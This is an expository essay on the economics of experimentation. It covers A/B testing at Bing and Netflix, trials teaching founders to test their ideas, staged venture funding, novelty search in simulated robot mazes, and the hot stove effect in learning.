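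If α is 3, the exponent is 1, and two half-size tests are worth as much as one full-size test. If α is 1.15, each half-size test has about 95% of the full-size test's value, so the two together are worth 1.9 times as much. If α is 5, the two together are worth half as much as the full-size test.

Azevedo and colleagues find that the choice depends on whether the distribution's third moment, the average of the cubes of the ideas' values, is finite. It is infinite if the tail is heavy enough. Each doubling in an idea's value multiplies its cube by 8 and divides the number of ideas that large by 2^α, so the third moment is finite only if α is above 3. When it is infinite, the firm should test every idea it has, however small the tests become. When it is finite and users are scarce, the firm should test only some of its ideas and divide all its users among them.

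The formula holds only for small tests. Adding users to an already very large test helps only with ideas whose value is close to zero, and mistakes about those do little harm. Returns to test size therefore always diminish eventually, whatever the shape of the tail.

### Bing's tests

In the draft, Azevedo and colleagues used 1,466 of 1,505 tests at Bing. The average measured change in the success rate was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the best idea gained 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations. Bing's engineers value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars. After allowing for noise, Azevedo and colleagues fitted a tail index of 1.15, which is far below 3. An index below 2 also means the variance is infinite. They estimated that a test with 1 million users would be worth 75% as much as one with 20 million.

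They then calculated what would happen if Bing tested 20% more ideas with the same total number of users. Each test would have a sixth fewer users but lose only about 1.3% of its value, so the total gain would rise by 18.49%. A later version of the paper, quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, puts the increase at 17.05% and reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

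The calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones, which was the weak point in Graham's plan for Y Combinator to fund many more companies. At Bing, there is some evidence for this assumption. In one part of Bing, engineers discarded about 20% of the ideas they had already developed because human raters disliked the results, but a preliminary analysis suggested that the ratings predicted little about how ideas did with real users. Managers' rankings can be poor too. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a Bing employee who in 2012 suggested changing how ad headlines appeared. The change needed only a few days' work, but managers gave it low priority and it waited more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%.

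A handful of extreme results largely determine the fitted index, so its two decimal places overstate its precision. Azevedo and colleagues worried that technical faults could create false outliers, so they removed every test that showed signs of a fault. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives an index of 1.31, which leads to the same advice.

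The choice of measure matters more. Bing's engineers care most about whether people use the search engine more in the long run. The fitted indices for the two measures of long-run use were 4 and 3.79, which would favour large tests, but they mean little because results on one measure varied by 0.158% from test to test, the same as the average standard error. The tests detected almost nothing about long-run use, so the case for small tests at Bing depends on measures that change within days.

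### When the tails are light

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) covers ideas whose values follow a bell curve. In its example, a firm has 1,000 business units, which we can think of as shops. The average idea lowers revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about one idea in six is an improvement. The paper gives a formula for the value of a test of any size. If the firm has plenty of such ideas and their gains add up, it can divide its shops as follows.

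| Shops per test | Ideas tested | Expected gain per idea | Total expected gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.40% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| 37 | 27 | 0.13% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The firm does best testing each idea in about 37 shops. With one shop per idea, even a very good result is more likely to be luck than a real improvement, so the firm never adopts anything. Testing one idea in all the shops would teach the firm far more about it than it needs to know. If the distribution of gains had tails like Bing's, the total would keep rising down the table.

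Light tails therefore favour a few large tests only when the budget is small. A firm with 40 shops should test one idea, while a firm with 4,000 should test about a hundred. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted bell curves to the results of three testing programmes at Netflix. Even with these light tails, they found that for one programme, with 250 million users to divide, the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude above the current one. This is because Netflix's tests, at several million users each, are far beyond the size at which another user adds the most.

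That calculation assumes that tests cost nothing. When Sudijono and colleagues included a fixed cost for each test, the best number of tests fell, but at every cost they tried it was still at least several times the number currently run. They don't disclose the costs they used, and they concede that some are hard to measure, such as the complexity that builds up as a company adds features.

Large firms usually choose the size of a test with a *power calculation*. They decide on the smallest gain they care about and include enough users to detect it 80% of the time. In the shop example, detecting a gain of 2.5% this way takes about 890 shops. If a test on all 1,000 shops would cost 1% of revenue, the most profitable test uses 110 shops and earns 0.16% of revenue on average. A test on 890 shops, with the usual rule of adopting only statistically significant gains, loses about 0.5%.

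### How many ideas work

Most ideas fail their tests. Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* gives a success rate of about one in three across Microsoft and 10–20% at Bing, where engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements. In a talk that the software company Amplitude summarised, he put the rate at 15% for Bing and about 10% for Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com. Airbnb's search team ran 250 tests in a year and a half and raised bookings by 6% in total, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies that about 20 of the 250 tests, or 8%, succeeded.

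When few ideas work, luck produces a large share of the apparent winners. Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 ideas work, that its tests detect 80% of the working ideas, and that 5% of the useless ones pass by chance. The firm will have 80 real winners and 45 false ones, so 64% of its apparent winners are real. By the same arithmetic, Kohavi finds that 89% of apparent winners are real when one idea in three works, but only 3.1% when one in 500 does.

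Small tests make this much worse. If the firm uses a hundredth of the users and the real gains are all modest, its tests will detect only about 8% of the working ideas, while 5% of the useless ones will still pass. That gives 8 real winners and 45 false ones, so only 15% of the winners are real. The real winners will also look far better than they are, because a working idea can pass such a noisy test only if its measured gain is at least 6.6 times its true gain.

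A study of button shapes probably went wrong in this way. Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%. The test covered 919 visits, but detecting a 2% gain would have taken about 516,000 users per version. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

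MarketerHire's *AB testing tips from Wharton* reports that Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte studied 2,700 tests run on the commercial platform Optimizely in 2014 and concluded that up to a quarter of the statistically significant results were false. Marketing BS illustrates the problem with a team that runs 100 tests, adopts 23 changes and reports a total improvement of 28%, even though sales are slightly down.

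Kohavi and colleagues want larger tests and Azevedo and colleagues want smaller ones, but they disagree less than it seems, because a firm that runs many small tests in search of a huge gain has to demand stronger evidence from each one. Such a firm would have discarded the button result, which was about two standard errors from zero, far short of the five in the draft's argument.

False winners also do little harm when adopting a useless idea costs nothing. At Netflix, Sudijono and colleagues found that, with no costs, the best p-value threshold for adopting ideas was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. The usual 0.05 threshold would be right if each adopted idea cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, or if the company minded a loss about 60 times as much as it valued an equal gain.

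### Shrinking and retesting

The standard correction is to shrink each measured gain towards the average for all ideas. How much to shrink depends on the noise in the test and on the distribution of true values, which a firm can estimate from its past tests. Azevedo and colleagues (2019) show that the shape of this distribution's tail makes a large difference. The table uses their figures for a Bing test with 20 million users and compares their heavy-tailed distribution with a bell curve of roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

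| Measured gain | Standard errors from zero | Best estimate, heavy tails | Best estimate, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.01% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.05% | 0.031% |
| 1.5% | 67 | 1.5% | 0.60% |

If the true effects of ideas follow a bell curve, the firm removes about 60% of every measured gain, large or small. If they have heavy tails, it removes most of a small gain, because most ideas do almost nothing and a small gain is probably luck. It leaves a very large gain nearly unchanged, because real gains of that size are much more common than flukes. With heavy tails, a gain of 2.39 standard errors would easily pass the usual test for statistical significance, yet the best estimate of the true gain is less than a fifth of the measured one. A firm that wrongly assumed a bell curve would undervalue its best idea by more than half.

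Shrinking relies on knowing the distribution, and the tail is the hardest part to estimate from past tests. Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham suggested a method that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. They split each test at random into two smaller ones and use the result of one half to predict the result of the other. If ideas that gain 0.1% in the first half gain 0.02% on average in the second, the firm can discount a 0.1% gain in a test the size of one half to 0.02%.

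The other remedy is to test the winners again. The firm chose them partly because they were lucky in the first test, but that luck doesn't carry over to a second test, so the second estimate isn't inflated. In the example of 1,000 ideas and small tests, 8 of the 53 winners were real. If the firm gives all 53 a full-size test, about 6 or 7 of the real ones and 2 of the false ones will pass, which raises the share of real winners from 15% to about 74%.

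Berman recommends this kind of two-stage testing, which resembles how investors fund a company in stages. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) describes a similar routine. Many features start with a small experiment, which engineers then extend to about 10% of users. The system automatically shuts down tests that seriously harm important measures.

### Ideas that don't behave like web pages

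The A/B testing problem assumes that users are the scarce resource. Sudijono and colleagues allow each user only one test at a time, but at Bing almost every user is in about 15 tests at once. In *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*, Kohavi writes that since 2014 Bing has been limited by how fast engineers can code new ideas, not by its testing system. Running 20% more tests might therefore require many more engineers. The ideas that Bing's raters had rejected are an exception because engineers had already coded them. The later version of the paper that Marketing BS quotes estimates that more tests would pay even if each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

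Bing can also show a half-finished feature to 1% of its users and release it to everyone the next day. A restaurant or a new drug can't be tested below a certain size, and expanding it after a success takes years. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their Bing results to younger products or to programmes against poverty. A funder of such programmes would first have to estimate how heavy the tail is there, and few funders have 1,500 comparable trials to do that with.

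The payoff adds up the gains from every adopted idea, which suits a search engine that can adopt both a faster page and a better spelling checker. A firm choosing a product name can use only its best idea. With Bing's tail index of 1.15, this difference matters little, because the best idea makes up so much of the total. Doubling the number of ideas multiplies the expected gain from the best one by 1.83, compared with 2 for the total. With an index of 3, it multiplies the best idea's expected gain by only 1.26, so extra ideas are worth much less to the firm.

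The firm in the model also chooses all its tests at once, so the results help it choose among the ideas it already has but can't lead it to new ones. This probably makes small tests look better than they are in ordinary product work. An engineer who learns from a large test that a faster page gained 0.05% can try making it faster still. In a small test, the same page would look like a failure, and the engineer would probably move on to something else.

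## Do ventures that test their ideas do better?

A new restaurant or app may have only a few dozen customers, so its founder may not gain as much from testing as Bing does. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which researchers taught randomly chosen founders to test their ideas as a scientist would.

### Teaching founders to test

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reported the first trial, of 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined it with three later trials, for a total of 759 firms. The firms came from many industries, with about a fifth in information technology and nearly a fifth in food services.

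Both groups of founders attended the same number of sessions, and each instructor taught both groups. All the founders learned to use interviews, surveys, A/B tests and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of a company's customers, costs, partners and so on. Founders in the control group applied these tools however they liked. The others also learned to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive falsifiable predictions from it, and design tests of those predictions. The trials therefore measure the effect of adding a theory to tools that both groups had. Felin and colleagues criticize the lean startup method for giving theory too little attention.

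One founder in London sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and the rest as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to sixteen months elsewhere. The table shows how the trained founders differed from the control group, with p-values in brackets. A pivot here is a major change in what the firm offers or whom it serves.

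| Trial | Firms | Chance of quitting | Number of pivots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

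The clearest result is that about 39% of trained founders dropped their project during the trial, compared with about 29% of the control group. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a founder who drops a bad idea early can spend her time and money on something better. But the trials don't show that the abandoned projects were bad, because nobody knows what they would have become.

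The evidence on pivots is less settled. In the first trial, training led to more pivots. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an earlier draft of the pooled paper, reported fewer. The final version reports that training raised the share of firms that pivoted exactly once from about 20% to 28%, and cut the share that pivoted more than twice from about 8% to 4%. This is plausible because a founder with a theory should know which change to try next and run out of promising changes sooner. But it is the third account of pivots from overlapping data, and the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

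Trained firms also took in about €7,000 more, a large gap given the overall average of €15,754. But many firms earned nothing and one earned €1.49 million, which alone raised its group's average by about €3,900. Revenue had a standard deviation of €83,052, so a plain comparison of two halves of the sample has a standard error of about €6,000, and chance would produce a gap of €7,000 roughly a quarter of the time. Camuffo and colleagues get a p-value of 0.03 by grouping firms by instructor when they estimate the error, which can understate the error when there are few groups. The estimated effect on revenue is positive in all four trials. The evidence that training raises revenue is decent, but weaker than the evidence that it makes founders quit.

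The gain may also depend on how far along the business is. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* analyses a British trial with 261 entrepreneurs, almost certainly the London one. Founders with a settled strategy used the training to fine-tune it, and their firms did better. Earlier-stage founders questioned the core of their plans, and nine months may be too short to see whether that helped.

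Camuffo and colleagues explain the quitting with a rule. A founder commits to an idea if she thinks its chance of success is above some threshold. If it is below, she pivots if she expects her next idea to be above the threshold, and otherwise quits. Training helps her find her better ideas first, but it also makes her more doubtful, which raises the threshold. If her current idea has a 20% chance and her next one has a 35% chance, she pivots with a threshold of 30% but quits with a threshold of 40%.

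This rule is risky where successes are rare and huge, because it is based only on the chance of success, not its size. A founder who followed it would drop an idea with a 1% chance of returning a thousand times the investment, which Graham would gladly fund. The trials can't show whether training leads founders to drop such ideas, because 759 mostly small firms probably don't include a future Airbnb, and sixteen months would be too short to recognise one.

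### Start-ups that adopt A/B testing

A much larger study, *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019), covers 35,918 technology start-ups founded between 2008 and 2013. It uses a database of the software behind websites to see when each start-up installed an A/B testing tool, along with estimates of each start-up's weekly page views from 2015 to 2018. About 17% used such a tool at some point.

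Nobody assigned the tools at random, and better firms may be more likely to adopt them. The researchers deal with this by adding controls one at a time. The paper reports its estimates as changes in the log of page views, and the table converts these changes to ordinary ratios.

| What the comparison allows for | Page views with A/B testing, compared with without |
|---|---|
| The week only | about 16 times as many |
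| Also any fixed differences between firms | 59% more |
| Also how many other web tools the firm uses | 13% more |
| Also each firm's own growth trend | 9% more |

The second row compares each firm with itself before and after it adopted the tool, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. Most of the rest disappears in the third row, because firms that install testing tools are installing other software too. Two checks support the remaining gain. Adopters' page views were not rising unusually fast in the year before they adopted, and the gain took about a year to appear. The researchers also ran the same analysis on cloud font libraries, which shouldn't affect growth much, and found no effect.

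These controls can't rule out another cause that arrives at the same time as the tool. If a start-up hires a good head of marketing who installs A/B testing in her first week, the estimated effect of the tool will include the effect of everything else she does. The number of other web tools a firm uses is only a rough measure of such changes. The researchers also couldn't see which tests the firms ran, or whether they ran any.

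*Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), the published version, reports an improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use. The 2019 draft reported about 10%. A change this large suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers adjust for which firms adopt, and the higher figures should be treated more cautiously than they were in the press coverage.

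In the draft, using a testing tool made both very high traffic and no traffic more likely. It raised the chance of a week with more than 100,000 page views by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 5%, and the chance of a week with no page views, the paper's stand-in for failure, by 0.7 points. The second effect is small, given that 28% of all the start-ups had no page views by the end of the study. The two effects showed up in different firms. For a two-year-old start-up whose founders had never worked at another start-up, the tool raised the chance of a week with no visitors by about 5 points and had no measurable effect on average traffic. For a similar seven-year-old firm, it raised page views by about 17% and left the chance of an empty week about the same.

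Koning and colleagues interpret this as a sign that young firms learn sooner that their idea doesn't work. They may be right, but a website can also become inactive because the company changed its name or moved to a new address. As in the training trials, it is also an assumption that the start-ups that closed early were right to close.

Small firms also have too few visitors to detect any but very large gains. The median start-up in the data had about 1,600 page views a week. The button experiment needed 516,000 users per version to detect a 2% gain, which would take such a site more than twelve years, even if every page view came from a different person. *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), a Duke University press release about the study, says that small, early start-ups without investors might benefit the most from A/B testing, but the draft's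 results by age suggest the opposite. The release adds that only 13% of these start-ups use A/B testing, compared with 25% of those with investors, but the low rate may be a sensible response to having few visitors.

### Money in stages

Investors in start-ups also run tests. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capital firms release money in rounds, each of which pays for the company to settle one uncertainty, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. After each round, the investors decide whether to keep funding the company or stop.

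Suppose a venture costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $80 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected net value is $8 million − $10 million = −$2 million, so paying the full cost upfront loses money on average. Now suppose the work has three stages, and the venture fails if any stage fails. We can work backwards from the last stage.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of passing | Value just before the stage |
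|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $0.5 million | 40% | 0.4 × 14 − 0.5 = $5.1 million |
| Trial with paying customers | $2.5 million | 50% | 0.5 × 33 − 2.5 = $14 million |
| Full launch | $7 million | 50% | 0.5 × 80 − 7 = $33 million |

The total cost and the overall chance of success haven't changed, but the venture is now worth $5.1 million instead of −$2 million. The investor spends $2.9 million on average, because she usually stops before the expensive part. Running the customer trial before the prototype, if that were possible, would raise her average spending to $4.15 million, because the trial costs five times as much as the prototype and rules out fewer ventures.

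All of the gain comes from stopping, which people find hard. If our investor funded the next stage half the time after a failure, the venture would be worth only $2.6 million. Kerr and colleagues think large companies often behave like this, because the managers of a failing project have careers that depend on it and the company can always find a little more money. Venture capitalists try to protect themselves by bringing in a new investor at each round, who has no past decision to defend, and by writing contracts that let them replace the chief executive. A company that struggles to stop projects has good reason to avoid risky ones, which may be why big firms are better at small improvements than at radical inventions.

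Staging adds a risk of its own, which investors call financing risk. A company that has passed its test may need money when nobody is lending or investing. If there is a 20% chance of this at each of the two later rounds, the value of our venture falls from $5.1 million to $2.9 million. The investor could pay for the first two stages together and face the risk only once, but she would lose one chance to stop, and the venture would be worth $2.3 million. Kerr and colleagues report that companies first funded in boom years failed more often but were worth more when they succeeded. This would make sense if investors back riskier companies when they expect the next round to be easy to fund.

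As evidence that the system works, Kerr and colleagues compared companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with others that started in the same industry and year with the same number of employees. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the venture-backed survivors together employed 364% as many people as their whole group had at the start, compared with 67% for the other survivors. The average venture-backed survivor was therefore about fifteen times the size of the average company in its group at the start, while the average survivor in the other group was about twice that size. Investors chose which companies to back and also gave them money and advice, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from funding companies in stages.

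The method also works only where a cheap early test helps predict the final result. A new kind of solar panel or biofuel may look good in a laboratory, but its cost is uncertain until someone builds a full-sized plant, and venture capitalists largely gave up on such companies after losing money on them. Drugs take just as long to develop, but a small firm can sell a partly tested drug to a large one. If the first experiment raises the drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, a large company will pay for that 5% chance. Sometimes a new tool makes a cheap test possible. TerraPower, a nuclear start-up that Bill Gates backed, uses supercomputers to simulate the inside of its reactor. Testing the design once would have required building a power plant for billions of dollars.

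### When the first test became cheap

In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power by the hour. Before then, an internet start-up had to buy enough servers for the users it hoped to attract, even though it would probably attract none. Renting costs more per unit, but a founder can put off buying servers until she knows whether she needs them. The file-storage company Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015 and then moved them to its own.

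Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used this change to study what happens when testing gets cheaper. They compared industries that could make good use of rented computers, such as online retail and social networks, with industries that couldn't, before and after 2006. The average size of a company's first investment fell by 20% in the industries that could, relative to those that couldn't, but companies that survived at least three years raised as much in total as before.

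Investors responded by backing nearly twice as many new companies a year, without a matching rise in second investments. They took fewer board seats and funded younger and less experienced founders. People in the industry call this "spray and pray", and Naval Ravikant, who founded the investment platform AngelList, compared early investing to "throwing darts in the dark". The first choices may be close to blind, but investors see what each company does with a little money before deciding whether to give it more, so their second choices are better informed.

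The new companies were more likely to fail. Ewens and colleagues argue that this was because many were long shots, not because investors had started funding worse companies. Suppose a company is worth $5 million and will be worthless if it fails its first test. Passing would raise its value to about $10 million if it had a 50% chance of passing, and to about $50 million if it had a 10% chance. Long shots that survive should therefore gain more value, and companies in the affected industries did gain nearly 20% more between their first and second funding rounds than similar companies elsewhere.

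The test is clever, but a company that takes its first money earlier in its life may also have more growing to do before the second round. Other things changed for internet companies in those years, including the arrival of the iPhone in 2007. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, which supplied some of the data.

The money also moved towards industries where early tests are quick and cheap. Companies working on complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less, got a smaller share of the total. March warned of the same drift inside organisations, but here it happened across an economy. The new investors also gave less guidance, while more of the founders were beginners. Ewens and colleagues think this helps explain the rise of programmes like Y Combinator, which can advise many young companies at once.

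### Founders who try again

If founders learn from their attempts, those on their second company should do better than those on their first. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) looked at this among founders with venture capital. According to strategy+business, a management magazine, the sample was several thousand companies from 1986 to 2003, and success meant going public or filing to do so. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, by one of the researchers (Lerner, 2010), gives success rates of 18% for first-time founders, 20% for those who had failed before and 30% for those who had succeeded.

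Founders may learn more from failure than first appears, because founders differ in ability and those who have failed are less able on average. Suppose half of all founders succeed 33% of the time, the other half succeed 3% of the time, and nobody learns anything. First-time founders would then succeed 18% of the time. Founders with one success would mostly be from the abler half, and would succeed about 30% of the time. Those with one failure would succeed about 15% of the time. Their actual success rate is 20%, and learning may explain some of the 5-point difference.

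The 5 points could also come partly or wholly from investors choosing well, rather than from founders learning. Founders whose companies have failed have to persuade investors to back them again, and those who manage it are probably better than the rest. The data leave out founders who learned nothing or whom nobody would fund.

*Skill vs Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, an earlier paper by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, attributed a large part of founders' success to skill. It found that backing from experienced investors raised the chance of success only for founders without a successful record, perhaps because the others didn't need the help. Their 2010 paper concentrates instead on a particular skill, choosing the right industry at the right time. Founders who had shown this skill also tended to beat other companies in the same industry the next time, which timing alone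 wouldn't explain. Gompers and colleagues suggest that suppliers and customers commit more readily to founders they think have good timing, and that this helps those founders succeed. Part of a second success may therefore come from the first, as with Jobs and Musk. Still, 70% of the founders who had succeeded once did not succeed the next time.

### Starting from what one can lose

The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy asked 27 expert founders to think aloud while they solved the problems of an imaginary start-up. Each had spent at least ten years running companies and had taken at least one public. Her 2001 paper *Causation and Effectuation* contrasts two ways of starting a business. Someone who reasons causally picks a goal, such as opening an Indian restaurant, then researches the market, estimates the return and raises the money. A founder can also reason *effectually*, starting from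 what she already has. If she can cook and has friends in offices, she might bring them lunch for a few weeks and see what happens. If they mostly want to talk to her about her travels, she may end up running tours.

The effectual founder also replaces expected return with *affordable loss*. She can't calculate the expected return on a new kind of business because nobody knows the odds, but she knows how much money and time she could lose without being ruined, and she risks no more than that on each step. She learns by acting, and she prefers customers and partners who commit something now to forecasts of what strangers might buy. Her small-stakes search differs from the method in the training trials mainly in that she starts without a theory to test.

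Sarasvathy studied only founders who had succeeded. If most founders who fail also start with what they have and limit their losses, those habits don't explain why companies succeed. Sarasvathy and her colleagues later compared the experts with business students, who reasoned more causally, but the students lacked experience as well as success. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues list effectuation alongside trial and error as an ordinary way for founders to decide. Founders in their control groups were free to use it, and on average they earned somewhat less than founders who worked from a theory. This is only indirect evidence against effectuation, since nobody taught the control groups to use it well.

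Affordable loss also rules out some ventures. A founder can test a lunch service with a weekend's cooking, but no first step towards a new nuclear reactor is small enough for most people to afford. The reactor's founder would need investors who can spread such losses over many companies, and they will want some estimate of the return.

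## When does feedback mislead a search?

A founder who tests every change and keeps the ones that work can still settle on a bad idea. Early results may improve for an idea that eventually fails, and one unlucky result may put her off a good one. Some results come so late, or vary so much, that she can't learn from them.

### Closer to the goal, but stuck

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls her fingers apart. To get free, she first has to push them together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem like this deceptive, because rewarding progress towards the goal keeps a search from reaching it.

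They tested the idea with a simulated robot that had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered the robot by turning its sensor readings into movements. The computer began with 250 simple networks, then repeatedly scored each one on a run through the maze and made altered copies of the highest scorers. The researchers compared three ways of scoring. One rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. Another, called *novelty search*, rewarded it for finishing far from where other robots had finished, whether or not that was near the goal. The third assigned scores at random.

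| Maze | Runs solved, rewarding closeness | Runs solved, rewarding novelty | Runs solved, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the robot has to move well away from the goal to reach it. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end two metres from the goal, where hundreds have stopped before, and another stops ten metres away in an empty corridor. The closeness rule favours the first, so the next generation goes back to the dead end, while novelty search favours the second. Even in the medium maze, where both rules always worked eventually, novelty search needed about 18,000 trial runs on average and the closeness rule about 56,000.

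Walls give novelty search a direction by limiting what a robot can do. Robots that keep crashing finish in the same few places as their predecessors, so after a while only a better driver can finish somewhere new. When two walls were removed, a robot could finish somewhere new just by driving into the empty space outside, and novelty search did hardly better than the closeness rule.

The results were similar, though less dramatic, for a simulated robot learning to walk on two legs. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance travelled. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as they can, and more than 40% of those runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

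Novelty search still relies on feedback. Someone has to decide what counts as different, and Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions because the goal was a place. When they instead counted a robot as new only if its distance from the goal was new, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Someone also has to recognise success, which in the maze meant checking whether the robot had finished within five units of the goal. A chemist who makes ever stranger compounds still has to test whether any of them treats the disease.

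Novelty search also doesn't improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its best solutions to a method that rewards progress, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Later researchers have mostly combined the two approaches. According to *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods keep a varied collection of solutions but make similar ones compete on quality. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats pure novelty search and search using a weighted sum of novelty and performance as separate problems.

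### Can great results be planned?

Thiel's remedy for getting stuck on a low hill is a long-range plan. Stanley and Lehman conclude almost the opposite in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, where they argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less guidance it gives about which way to go. Their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends the argument from robots to science, careers and invention.

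*Review Essay*, which discusses the book, explains the argument with vacuum tubes. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, contained more than 18,000, but nobody in 1900 who wanted to build a computer would have started by improving radio receivers. Stanley and Lehman call such inventions stepping stones and argue that the stepping stones to a distant goal usually don't resemble it.

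They accept that modest goals work, and the review explains the moon landings in a similar way. By the 1960s engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to approach, which they couldn't do in 1865, when Jules Verne proposed, not entirely seriously, firing people into space from a cannon.

The stepping stones are easy to identify only in hindsight, however. Most odd devices of 1900 led to nothing, and histories of computing leave them out. Once good vacuum tubes existed, ENIAC's builders had a definite goal and reached it. The examples therefore support the claim that a distant goal is a poor guide to the first steps, but not the broader claim that people would do better without goals.

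Searching for novelty alone also becomes less useful as the number of possibilities grows, as the maze without outer walls showed. Stanley and Lehman suggest that scientists should follow what they find interesting instead. The review's example is Percy Spencer, who noticed a chocolate bar melting in his pocket as he stood near a working radar set and went on to invent the microwave oven. Other people had noticed the heating before him, but Spencer, a leading expert on radar tubes, was the first to investigate. His sense of what was interesting, built up over years of work, was also a signal. The reliability of such a signal is hard to judge because few people record the interesting ideas that came to nothing.

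### The hot stove

People avoid whatever has gone badly, so they never collect the evidence that would correct a bad first impression. Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

Suppose one button always pays 3 points, and another pays 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. A learner starts with the second button and switches for good if its average so far drops below 3. One time in five, her first press pays nothing, so she switches, believing the better button is worthless. The chance that she has switched is 49% after three presses and 75% in the long run. She never discovers the mistake, because after switching she only sees the safe button pay 3. If she instead overrates the risky button, she will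 keep pressing it until its average comes down.

The problem is much worse when successes are rare. If the risky button gave 1,000 points one time in a hundred, it would average 10 points a press, yet 99% of learners who followed this rule would give up on it after one press.

In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto choose between the first pair of buttons 400 times, showing them only the payoff of the button they pressed. They chose the better button 48% of the time, and three pressed it only once. When the risky button paid 32 points one time in ten, again 3.2 on average, they chose it only 22% of the time. Seventeen of the 42 pressed it ten times or fewer, and someone who presses it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the prize.

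Part of that second result has another cause. People tend to judge from a few recent results, which usually don't include a rare prize. Earlier experiments with the same buttons found less caution, with 63% and 28% choosing the better one. Biele, Erev and Ert found in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk in games where the odds changed over time. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the task.

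Some evidence also comes from companies. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that senior managers who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks held less debt and invested less than other senior managers. They may have become too cautious, or they may have learned how dangerous debt is. Cautious firms may also prefer to hire them.

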